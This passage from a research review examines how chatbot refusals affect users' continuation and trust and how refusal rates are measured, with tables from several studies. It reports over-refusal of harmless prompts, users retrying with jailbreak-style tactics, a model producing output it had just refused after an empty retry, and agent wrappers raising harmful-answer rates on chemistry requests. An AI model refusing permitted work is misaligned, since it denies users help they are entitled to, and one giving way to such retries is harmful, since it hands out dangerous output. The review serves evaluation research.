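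Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can estimate how strong a hidden factor would need to be to overturn a result. For 6 of the 13 main results, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. This is only partly reassuring because Kireyev ran the check on the simpler matched comparisons. Two of the six results show no clear effect in the main analysis, so only four of the seven clear losses meet that threshold.

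The table below lists those seven losses. The last column shows each loss divided by the share of users who would probably have continued if the model had answered. The column uses rates from Kireyev's check for labelling errors.

| Model and type of log | Period | Change in users continuing, in points (95% interval) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, risky prompts | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 51% |
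| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023 version), risky prompts | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b, public demo | Apr–Aug 2023 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Jan 2024 version), risky prompts | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 32% |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | Aug–Oct 2024 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b, public demo | Apr–Aug 2023 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 24% |
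| GPT-4o, risky prompts | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 29% |

Kireyev reports that a refusal from GPT-4o reduced the share of people who continued by 2.6 times as many percentage points in general traffic as among risky prompts, and takes this as evidence that the effect depends on who the users are. Much of the difference arises because more people in general traffic would have continued without a refusal, about 18% compared with 10% among risky prompts. The relative drops are closer, at 42% and 29%.

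The other six results show no clear effect, for different reasons. With GPT-4.1 mini, the most recent model, the estimate was −0.2 points and very precise. But only about 1 or 2% of those users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could hardly have lowered that share. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, the interval runs from −11.5 to +1.8 points, so a substantial loss is still possible.

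GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, with an estimated gain of 8.2 points, although the interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2. Its users left 41% of their messages after a refusal empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Across the 13 logs, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. Users who continue after a refusal are therefore usually still trying to get the same thing, so continuing is weak evidence of whether they are satisfied or trust the model.

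A user who abandons a conversation after a refusal may not have given up on the chatbot. One matched pair came from a single user who sent the same prompt twice in a month, abandoned the conversation where the model refused and continued the one where it answered. If the refusal came first, the user had tried again in a new conversation, but Kireyev's method counts this as a loss. Such retries may be common, since both conversations came from the same internet address in 77 to 84% of the matched pairs in the three largest logs. The losses for the two GPT-4 Turbo versions remained when Kireyev matched only different users, but that doesn't show whether the people who left came back later.

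None of these models is current. The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, and all seven clear losses come from logs that end by November 2024. Kireyev acknowledges that both sources of logs were free research services that attracted many enthusiasts. The results show that refusals ended some conversations early, but they can't be used to estimate the effect for today's chatbots.

### Whether people dislike bad refusals or all refusals

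Developers can reduce much of users' dissatisfaction with refusals without making models less safe if people mainly dislike refusals that are clumsy or unnecessary. But if people dislike being refused even when a request is dangerous, some dissatisfaction is unavoidable when a model refuses, and training a model to please users will tend to weaken its safeguards.

Pasch's data provide decent evidence that unnecessary refusals are part of the problem. In 70% of safety refusals, OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged the prompt. Many of those prompts were requests for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of comparisons and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Part of that gap may be because the other model was also more likely to refuse flagged prompts, which would produce more ties and fewer losses. The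 figures don't separate this effect from users being more willing to accept those refusals.

Wording seems to matter less. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people were still far less satisfied with an explained refusal than with an answer. Pasch found that the win rate of safety refusals rose 9 points for each standard deviation of length, but longer refusals may also contain more useful advice. Kireyev found something similar for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, where the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. The intervals overlap, and even the long refusals had a clear penalty.

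The evidence that people dislike justified refusals is weaker. When the moderation tool flagged a prompt for illegal activity, users preferred the refusal in 15% of comparisons and the other response in 34%. But some flagged prompts were probably harmless, and some of the other responses may also have declined, but more helpfully.

Nahar and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since people disliked refusals that said only that the system couldn't answer, without any moral judgment. But the questions were ordinary, so the results don't show how people react when a model refuses a dangerous request.

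Kireyev's method can't measure how users react to requests that a model always refuses, because it needs answered versions of the same request for comparison. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts and its refusals were too predictable, which is one reason Kireyev left it out of the main results. The method therefore works best on borderline requests, where a refusal is most likely to seem arbitrary.

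Both explanations are probably partly right. People want answers, and the wording of a refusal makes only a modest difference to that. They also seem to resent a refusal less when the reason for it is obvious. A better test would start with real requests and have independent judges decide which ones a model should refuse. Researchers could then vary the wording of the refusals and see whether users still disliked the ones the judges considered right.

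### Trust after the first reaction

None of these researchers measured trust over time. Zheng and colleagues came closest by asking people how likely they were to keep using the chatbot. The average was about 5.5 out of 7 after a full answer and 2.5 after a direct refusal, but people answered moments after reading the response. Nahar and colleagues showed people 18 responses, but in one sitting, and asked them to rate satisfaction and accuracy. A vote on Chatbot Arena covers one exchange, and Kireyev measured nothing after the next message.

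A user's first reaction to a refusal may be a poor guide to what they think or do later. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a refusal might be evidence of integrity, since the company has kept to a principle at the risk of annoying a customer. The woman with the ibuprofen might be irritated when a chatbot won't discuss her tablets, then decide a week later that it was being responsible. She might also conclude that it is useless for anything medical and stop asking. The next section covers the related possibility that refusals make people believe a model's other answers more.

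To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about their trust before and after they encounter refusals in ordinary use, and follow them for at least a few weeks. Existing logs could provide an easier first step. WildChat, the source of most of Kireyev's data, includes the time of each conversation and an anonymised internet address. Researchers could use these to check whether people whose requests the model refused were less likely to return on another day.

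## Whether refusals make users believe the other answers more

Refusals might make users believe a chatbot's other answers more, even when the refusals annoy them. Suppose the woman with the ibuprofen once asked her chatbot how to get into her sister's email account, and it declined. When she later asks about her tablets and gets a confident yes, she may think that such a careful chatbot wouldn't answer a medical question unless it was sure. The few relevant experiments found little sign of this effect, but none tested a refusal like the one in this example.

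### When a refusal is evidence of accuracy

A user who trusts a model's other answers more because it refuses some questions is reasoning soundly if the model tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong. For example, a model that would get 70 of 100 questions right might refuse 20 of the 100, including 15 it would have got wrong. It would then get 65 of the other 80 right, so 81% of the answers the user sees would be correct, compared with 70% if it had answered everything.

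Now let the model refuse 20 questions for reasons unrelated to error, such as a policy against certain subjects. Of those 20 answers, 14 would have been right and 6 wrong, the same proportions as in the full set. The model gets 56 of the other 80 right, which is still 70%. In general:

change in accuracy = r × (a − c) / (1 − r)

Here r is the share of questions the model refuses, a is the accuracy it would have if it answered every question, and c is the accuracy it would have on the refused questions. In the first case, accuracy changes by 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.8, or about 11 percentage points. In the second, c equals a, so accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy can also fall. If the policy covers a subject the model knows well, so that 18 of the 20 refused answers would have been right, accuracy on the remaining questions falls from 70% to 65%.

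So a knowledge refusal can be a sign that the other answers are more accurate, but a safety refusal, such as the one about the email account, isn't necessarily. If the woman can't tell which kind of refusal she got and thinks the first two cases are equally likely, she should expect about 76% of the remaining answers to be right.

Even a well-aimed knowledge refusal doesn't always justify more trust, because it also reveals gaps in the model's knowledge. A user who had assumed the model was right 90% of the time should lower her estimate to 81% after learning the true figures in the first case. Refusing can also improve accuracy while leaving many answerable questions unanswered. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 made the fewest factual errors when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

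### Answers from a system that sometimes declines

The most direct test of the hypothesis is Nahar and colleagues' experiment with 599 Americans. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer to each question and, on instruction, a fabricated one. Each participant saw 18 responses in random order, in one of five groups of about 120 people:

| Group | Correct answers | Fabricated answers | Refusals |
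|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Rare refusals, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Rare refusals, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Frequent refusals, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Frequent refusals, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 |

All the refusals were knowledge refusals. The explained ones cited missing or conflicting information, which is a clear sign of care. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and their satisfaction with each response on five-point scales. They also estimated how confident the AI was.

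People did not judge answers from the refusing systems to be more accurate than answers from the system that never refused (p = 0.79 for any difference between the groups). They didn't think the AI was more confident in those answers either. Overall ratings of the system, which included perceived trustworthiness and reliability, also didn't differ significantly between groups. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people take a refusal as a sign of doubt about one question, not as a sign that the system has high standards for all its answers.

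People gave the refusals themselves low satisfaction ratings. They rated a fabricated answer about 1.6 points more satisfying than a refusal, although they rated it about 0.8 points less accurate than a correct answer. Explanations raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were frequent, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with rare, explained ones. The two refusals alone account for this gap, since 16 responses averaging 3.38 and two averaging 1.91 give an overall average of 3.22. The refusals therefore don't seem to have raised satisfaction with the other 16 answers.

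However, this was a hard test of the hypothesis. The researchers set the mix of responses so that exactly half of the answers in every group were fabricated, which meant the refusals gave participants no good reason to believe the other answers more. Participants may have sensed this, since a system that declines two questions but makes up eight answers doesn't look very careful. If the system had refused only questions it would have got wrong, the share of correct answers would have risen from 50% to 56% with two refusals, or 64% with four. People might respond to refusals like that, though they would need to notice the difference.

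The random order also diluted any effect, because some answers came before the first refusal and so couldn't have benefited from it. On average, these made up a third of the answers in the groups with rare refusals and a fifth in the groups with frequent refusals.

Showing the answers in random order seems to allow a fair test of how a refusal affects ratings of later answers, although Nahar and colleagues say it prevented them from examining this. Among people who saw a particular answer fifth, for example, chance determined who had already seen a refusal. The researchers have published their data, so if the files record the order, someone could check whether those people rated that answer differently from the rest.

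These ratings also don't measure reliance, so a refusal could have changed how much people relied on the system without changing the ratings. Still, the result agrees with earlier work that Nahar and colleagues cite, in which people judged a system that withheld its uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction. Refusals did little to lower people's opinion of a system in these studies, though they may not do much to raise it.

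People with a strong need for definite answers were the exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from fabricated ones. If a developer removed knowledge refusals to please these users, they would get more wrong answers and be less able than others to spot them.

### Answers that come with "I'm not sure"

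A model can also express doubt and answer anyway. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects reliance. In the experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most lay people wouldn't know the answers. Three groups had help from a fictional AI search engine, whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and a fourth had no AI. All four groups could search the internet.

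The search engine was wrong on four of the eight questions. One group saw no expressions of doubt. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one.

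| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answers, of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Participant's final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct system answers accepted | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Wrong system answers accepted | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |

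(People without AI never saw the system's answers, so their column shows how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and their confidence in it, and made their final answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but none were significant. An exploratory analysis (last two rows) suggests that first-person hedges reduced over-reliance by about 15 points without making people reject more correct answers, a better result than that of most warnings in the earlier section.

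Even random hedges could help because they gave people a reason to check the answers. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Rejecting the hedged answers without checking would not have helped, since half of them were right. Users who couldn't check or didn't have time might benefit much less.

The benefit would also be smaller with a more accurate search engine. If the engine were right on 90% of questions and acceptance rates stayed the same, first-person hedges would raise the accuracy of users' final answers by about 3 points, from 83% to 86%.

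Kim's experiment also allows a rough test of whether expressing doubt about some answers adds credit to the rest. If it does, people should accept unhedged answers more readily from a system that sometimes hedges than from one that never does. Kim and colleagues didn't test this comparison, but their estimates include the necessary figures:

| | System that never hedged | Unhedged answers, first-person group | Unhedged answers, impersonal group |
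|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system's answer | 80.9% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers accepted | 88.5% | 92–93% | 94.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 67.0% | 56.4% | 67.2% |

People in the impersonal group agreed with unhedged answers about 4 points more often than people whose system never hedged, as the hypothesis predicts. People in the first-person group agreed slightly less often than those who saw no hedges, and they accepted fewer of the wrong unhedged answers. Their final answers were right 73.6% of the time on unhedged questions, close to the 75.7% on hedged ones and well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Most of the benefit of first-person hedges therefore seems to have come from people becoming more careful in general.

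Chance could explain these differences, because each group had around 100 people, the agreement figures have standard errors of 5 to 7 points, and the estimates come from separate statistical models. At least one participant did reason in the hypothesized way, writing "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." That assumption was wrong in this experiment. It would have been reasonable if the hedges had matched the model's real confidence, as they did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. The confident answers would then have been more accurate, just as the remaining answers are when a model refuses questions it would probably get wrong.

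First-person hedges didn't make the system seem more honest either. They left its trustworthiness rating almost unchanged, at 3.86 compared with 3.90 without them, and reduced people's desire to use it from 3.25 to 2.91.

There is also some evidence that caution about one answer carries over to others. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot. Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants said they had become more cautious, more inclined to scrutinise answers or less trusting when the tool wasn't active. These results are self-reported, and the study tested warnings rather than refusals. Some participants described the tool as reassurance or a safety net, and people who see it that way might relax when no warning appears.

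### Leaving out the doubtful parts

One experiment found that visible omissions were associated with higher trust. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 IBM employees read short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in the original text were wrong. One group saw that text unchanged, and three others saw it with the wrong facts highlighted, replaced with "[..]", or made vague. A fifth group saw the correct facts highlighted and gave ratings similar to those for the original. Participants then judged whether statements were true, and could check them on Wikipedia.

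| Version | Trust, of 5 | Perceived correctness, of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
| Wrong facts cut, gaps marked | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

The marked gaps in the third row are a bit like small knowledge refusals, so they may have raised trust in the way the hypothesis describes. People may also have trusted the text more because they could see that cutting the wrong facts had made it more accurate. The vague version in the last row was trusted exactly as much, although it had no marks to show that the system was holding anything back. This suggests that people were responding mainly to the accuracy of what remained. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest extra effect of the marks.

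The filtering was also unrealistically accurate, because Do and Geyer used human judgments of which facts were wrong. A real system would sometimes cut a true statement and leave a false one. If people took the gaps as proof of careful checking, they would believe the remaining false statement more.

Research on AI systems other than chatbots has found that declining a question can also affect how users judge that question. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that hid predictions likely to mislead clinicians. Hiding them partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But when clinicians learnt that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors, meaning that they more often missed conditions that were present. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there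 was nothing to find.

A chatbot user could make a similar mistake. If the chatbot declines to discuss the woman's tablets, she might conclude that they aren't very dangerous, or that they are. What a system says when it declines may influence such guesses. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people looked for animals in wildlife photographs, and the message they got when the AI deferred to them affected their accuracy.

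### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have placed a safety refusal before an unrelated factual answer and measured whether people believed that answer more. It wouldn't be hard to run:

1. Each participant asks a chatbot for the contact details of an invented landlord. At random, the chatbot provides them, declines on privacy grounds, or says it has no such information. The request is the same each time, so only the response differs.
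2. The participant then asks an unrelated factual question, such as whether two common medicines are safe together. The chatbot gives the same answer in all three groups. Some participants get a correct answer and others get a wrong one.
3. The participant accepts or rejects the answer and earns money for the right decision. They also estimate how likely the answer is to be correct.
4. The researchers compare how often each group accepted correct and wrong answers, and tell everyone afterwards which answers were wrong.

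If a safety refusal made people accept more answers of both kinds, it would have increased over-reliance, because a privacy rule isn't evidence of what the chatbot knows about medicines. If acceptance rose only after the knowledge refusal, people would be sensibly distinguishing between the two kinds of refusal. Acceptance could also fall after either refusal, for instance if people were annoyed or thought the chatbot incompetent. The estimates in the third step would help show whether people had changed their minds about the chatbot or were just reacting to it.

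The main difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in acceptance of a single wrong answer, the researchers would need about 1,500 people per group who saw that answer. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number needed, but the effect of one refusal might fade during the conversation. A longer version of the study could repeat the refusals over several days, which would be closer to how people encounter them in ordinary use.

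## What a refusal rate measures

Users encounter refusals one at a time, but developers and researchers report them as a rate:

refusal rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

A refusal rate is the share of a model's responses that count as refusals. Choosing the prompts and deciding what counts as a refusal are difficult, and different choices can produce very different rates for the same model.

### How the test conditions affect the rate

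Li and colleagues tested 16 models on harmful prompts. The models declined or avoided 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, a category that includes medicine and law. If nine-tenths of a test's prompts were about violent crimes and the rest asked for specialised advice, these models would score about 90%. If the proportions were reversed, they would score about 52%, although their behaviour would be the same.

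Small changes in wording also affect the refusal rate. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about the user's feelings before harmless requests. When the sentence expressed distress instead of calm, the refusal rate rose from 6% to 23% for Qwen3-8B and from 17% to 21% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models.

A model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, can affect its refusal rate even more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It then retested five of the models on 36 of those questions with different system prompts. The rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. The refusal rate a developer measures without a system prompt may therefore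 be a poor guide to how often another company's product built on that model will refuse.

Refusal rates also depend partly on chance, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of small models, found that a single test of a prompt gave the same verdict as repeated tests 92.5% of the time, and it recommends testing each prompt at least three times. Chance affects a claim that a model refuses one particular request more than it affects the model's overall refusal rate, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average.

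### How testers detect refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to detect a refusal. Testers can search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", use a classifier trained to recognise refusals, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge.

Searching for phrases works because many models refuse in formulaic ways. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". But Li and colleagues found that the formulas change. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. A phrase list built around "I'm sorry" would show a steep fall in refusals over those two years, even if only the wording had changed. About 10% of the refusals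 in their study were also implicit, meaning the model never directly said it wouldn't do what the user asked.

A detector's mistakes affect the published rate as follows:

measured rate = s × R + f × (1 − R)

Here R is the true refusal rate, s is the share of real refusals that the detector catches, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as refusals. As an invented example, suppose two models both refuse 60% of prompts, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their other responses. If it catches 95% of the first model's formulaic refusals but only 80% of the second's more varied ones, the measured rates will be 59% and 50%. The first model would look considerably more cautious, even though both refuse equally often.

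*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors with human labels on a deliberately difficult set of prompts. A trained classifier called WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review, reports that language models have become the default judges in studies of refusal rates. Careful researchers use a panel of models from different companies, because a single judge may be biased when it assesses responses from models in its own family. They might count a response as a refusal only if three of five judges agree. Judges can be quite accurate. GPT-5.5, the judge Li and colleagues used, matched the human labels for 95 of 100 responses when it sorted them into full, partial and non-compliance.

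A classifier that detects harmful content is poorly suited to measuring refusals, because it labels both a refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless question as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal with both a harm classifier and phrase matching, and the classifier usually gave lower figures than phrase matching did for models that had gone through further training.

### Partial answers and evasions

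Partial answers made up 4% of the responses in Li and colleagues' study, but they may be more common in technical fields. On the riskiest prompts in RefusalBench, half of 18 leading models showed a pattern of hedging and then helping, which a yes-or-no count of refusals can't capture.

How testers count partial answers can even change which model looks more cautious, as in this invented example:

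| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of 100 prompts | 50 | 60 |
| Answered in part | 30 | 5 |
| Answered in full | 20 | 35 |
| Refusal rate if partial answers count as answers | 50% | 60% |
| Refusal rate if partial answers count as refusals | 80% | 65% |

Testers can avoid the problem by publishing the first three rows instead of a single rate. Readers would still need to know what the partial answers contained, since half of a dangerous answer may be harmless or may contain the information that makes it dangerous.

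Some responses neither refuse nor help. If the woman with the ibuprofen wrote that she was panicking about her tablets, a chatbot might reassure her at length without telling her whether the tablets were safe to take together. Miao and colleagues found responses like this to harmless emotional requests, and point out that a refusal rate doesn't capture them. Annotators read 128 responses from each model and classed 30 of Llama's and 18 of Qwen's as non-answers, which included both refusals and sympathetic evasions.

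Non-answers make up 23% of Llama's responses, slightly more than its refusal rate of 21%, which is consistent with the refusal count missing some evasions. But they make up only 14% of Qwen's responses, well below its refusal rate of 23%, so its refusal count seems to have included some responses that the annotators considered real answers. The study covered only two small models, so it can't show how common evasions are in current chatbots, but it suggests that refusal counts can be either too low or too high.

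### Why refusals and harmful answers don't add up to 100%

A model that refuses 46% of harmful requests does not necessarily give harmful answers to the other 54%. Lee, Sriram and Erichson show this in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026). They tested four OpenAI models on 50 openly harmful chemistry requests, with three attempts at each. They tested each model alone and inside several science agents, which are programs that give a model extra instructions and tools and let it work in several steps. The table shows the results for an agent called DrugAgent.

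| Model | Refusal rate, alone | Attack success rate, alone | Refusal rate, in DrugAgent | Attack success rate, in DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 2.7% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

DrugAgent cut GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate by 37 percentage points, but the attack success rate did not rise. It fell from four responses in 150 to two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least 51% of the model's responses and at least 90% of the agent's were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The totals don't show what these responses contained, but Lee and colleagues mention incomplete and technically unsuccessful answers as possibilities. If the responses were harmless only because the model failed at the chemistry, more capable models may give more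 harmful answers.

The same agent also cut GPT-5.2's refusals sharply, and half of the responses were harmful. A tester who saw only the refusal rates would know that both models refused much less inside DrugAgent, but not that only one of them had become much more dangerous.

A phrase search counted the refusals, and three judges, all using GPT-5.5, separately decided which answers were harmful. Some responses could therefore count as both a refusal and a harmful answer. The judges may also have gotten some of the chemistry wrong.

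The two rates aren't completely unrelated, however. If no response counts as both a refusal and a harmful answer, then:

attack success rate ≤ 100% − refusal rate

A model that refuses almost every harmful request can give few harmful answers, but one that refuses few requests may give many or none. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sent 631 requests for toxin designs to 32 models and screened the outputs with specialist software. For the five models that refused more than 90% of requests, the software flagged at most 1.1% of outputs as a potential risk. For the ten that refused nothing, it flagged between 0% and 24.4%, largely because some models were much better at biology than others.

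Across all 32 models, the correlation between refusal rate and flagged outputs was close to zero (−0.05). Among the 27 models that refused less often, it was positive (0.47), since models that refused some of the requests also tended to be more capable when they complied. The flags are software predictions that nobody tested in a laboratory, so they don't show how many outputs would have been dangerous.

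### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest, the first test dedicated to over-refusal, has 250 hand-written safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

If that pattern holds, a higher refusal rate on harmful prompts is ambiguous. The model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may have become quicker to refuse anything that sounds alarming. Testers can separate these explanations only if they score harmful and harmless prompts together. One way is Youden's J:

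J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

J is calculated the same way as a user's discrimination between correct and wrong answers. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update raises a model's refusal rate from 85% to 95% on harmful prompts and from 5% to 30% on harmless ones. The developer could truthfully announce that the model now refuses more harmful requests, even though its J fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

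RefusalBench's prompts come in sets of three, which ask for the same kind of work on targets with low, intermediate or high biological risk. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing between levels of risk, with a J of 0.787, but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk prompts, so it was presumably refusing more of the safer ones.

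A high J still doesn't prove that a model has good judgment. Weidener and colleagues present all of their main prompts as legitimate research, so someone could reasonably argue that a model should answer even the high-risk ones. J also gives equal weight to failures on harmful and harmless prompts, regardless of how common or serious each kind of failure is in real use.

### When a test stops separating models

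A benchmark, or standard set of test prompts, is saturated when the models people want to compare all score similarly on it, often near the maximum. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that well-known over-refusal tests were also close to saturated for the six models it tested.

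*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examines HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five benchmarks into one score, for this and other problems. Four of the five could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the October 2026 audit, models' average pass rates were between 92% and 94% on three of these: SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts, so the difference between 92% and 94% on that part is just four prompts.

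The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67, so it still separated the models. Stewart and colleagues wanted to know whether its score measured one underlying tendency. They used item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. The theory treats each model as a pupil with an unknown ability and each prompt as a question. In its basic form:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

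Here θ is the model's ability to respond safely, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Researchers estimate all three values from the record of which models passed which prompts.

One ability may not be enough to describe a model, just as a single score would poorly describe a pupil who is good at maths but bad at French. Stewart and colleagues therefore compared versions with one and several abilities. Using data on 81 models and 398 prompts, they fitted each version to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a version gave to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and perfect predictions would score 0.

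| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| The same 67% chance of passing for every prompt | 0.634 | 53% |
| One ability | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities | 0.258 | 77% |

(The first row and the last column are calculations from the published figures.)

The version with three abilities was clearly better than the basic version with one, but the size of the gap is misleading. An even simpler version with one ability, which assumed that all prompts separate models equally sharply, scored 0.330, so the basic version's 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit as well as having too few abilities. The comparison between 0.322 and 0.258 is fairer, and the version with three abilities still did better in every test.

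The three abilities correspond to three kinds of prompt in HarmBench: direct requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright results understandably differ from the rest, because whether a model reproduces a text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that memorised more song lyrics could therefore get a lower safety score.

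Without the copyright prompts, the case for separate abilities is much weaker. Separating direct requests from those with context reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%. Models' abilities on these two kinds of prompt were also strongly correlated (0.785). The audit is good evidence that copyright prompts should be scored separately, but a single tendency could still explain most of the other results.

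A single combined score can also distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall ability, the two companies' models still differed on 13 prompts. When they matched models separately within each of the three kinds of prompt, the models differed on only one prompt. This suggests that the mixture of prompts caused much of the apparent difference between the companies. But the matching used the same prompts that the researchers were testing, so it may also have hidden real differences.

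Stewart and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The 81 models were a convenience sample, and models from the same developer often share training methods, so they can't be treated as 81 independent cases. Only 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Two language models judged the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score, so a mildly imperfect response counted the same as a dangerous one. The results apply only to one release of HELM Safety, and HarmBench's original scoring method might have produced different results.

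### What refusal rates are good for

Refusal rates are still useful, partly because they are easy to measure. A phrase search takes very little computing, and people can usually recognise a refusal without specialist knowledge. Judging whether an answer is harmful can require a chemist or a biologist, and language models may be poor substitutes. In Quan and colleagues' study, the best language-model judge caught only 17.5% of the outputs that specialist software had flagged. An attack success rate based on such a judge could look reassuringly low because the judge missed harmful outputs.

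Refusal rates are also fairly easy to reproduce. Another team can apply the same list of phrases to the same responses and get the same number. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* gives this as one reason to prefer phrase matching to judges that a company controls, because the company can change or withdraw them.

Refusal rates are well suited to finding regressions, meaning cases where a change makes a model worse. Testers rerun the test after each change with the same prompts, settings and detector. Even a detector that misses a quarter of refusals can show a large drop in the refusal rate, as long as the model's way of refusing hasn't changed.

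Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of harmful prompts in this way, but counted harmful answers instead of refusals. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 18% of the prompts after safety training, and to 73% after further training on harmless material. A developer who tested the model only before the further training would have missed this increase.

Refusal rates can also help explain changes in other safety scores. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) rated the harmfulness of several model families across releases, on a scale that put refusals in the lowest category. On that scale, a model can look less harmful because its answers have improved or because it answers less often. The refusal rate helps distinguish the two. In the study, newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors.

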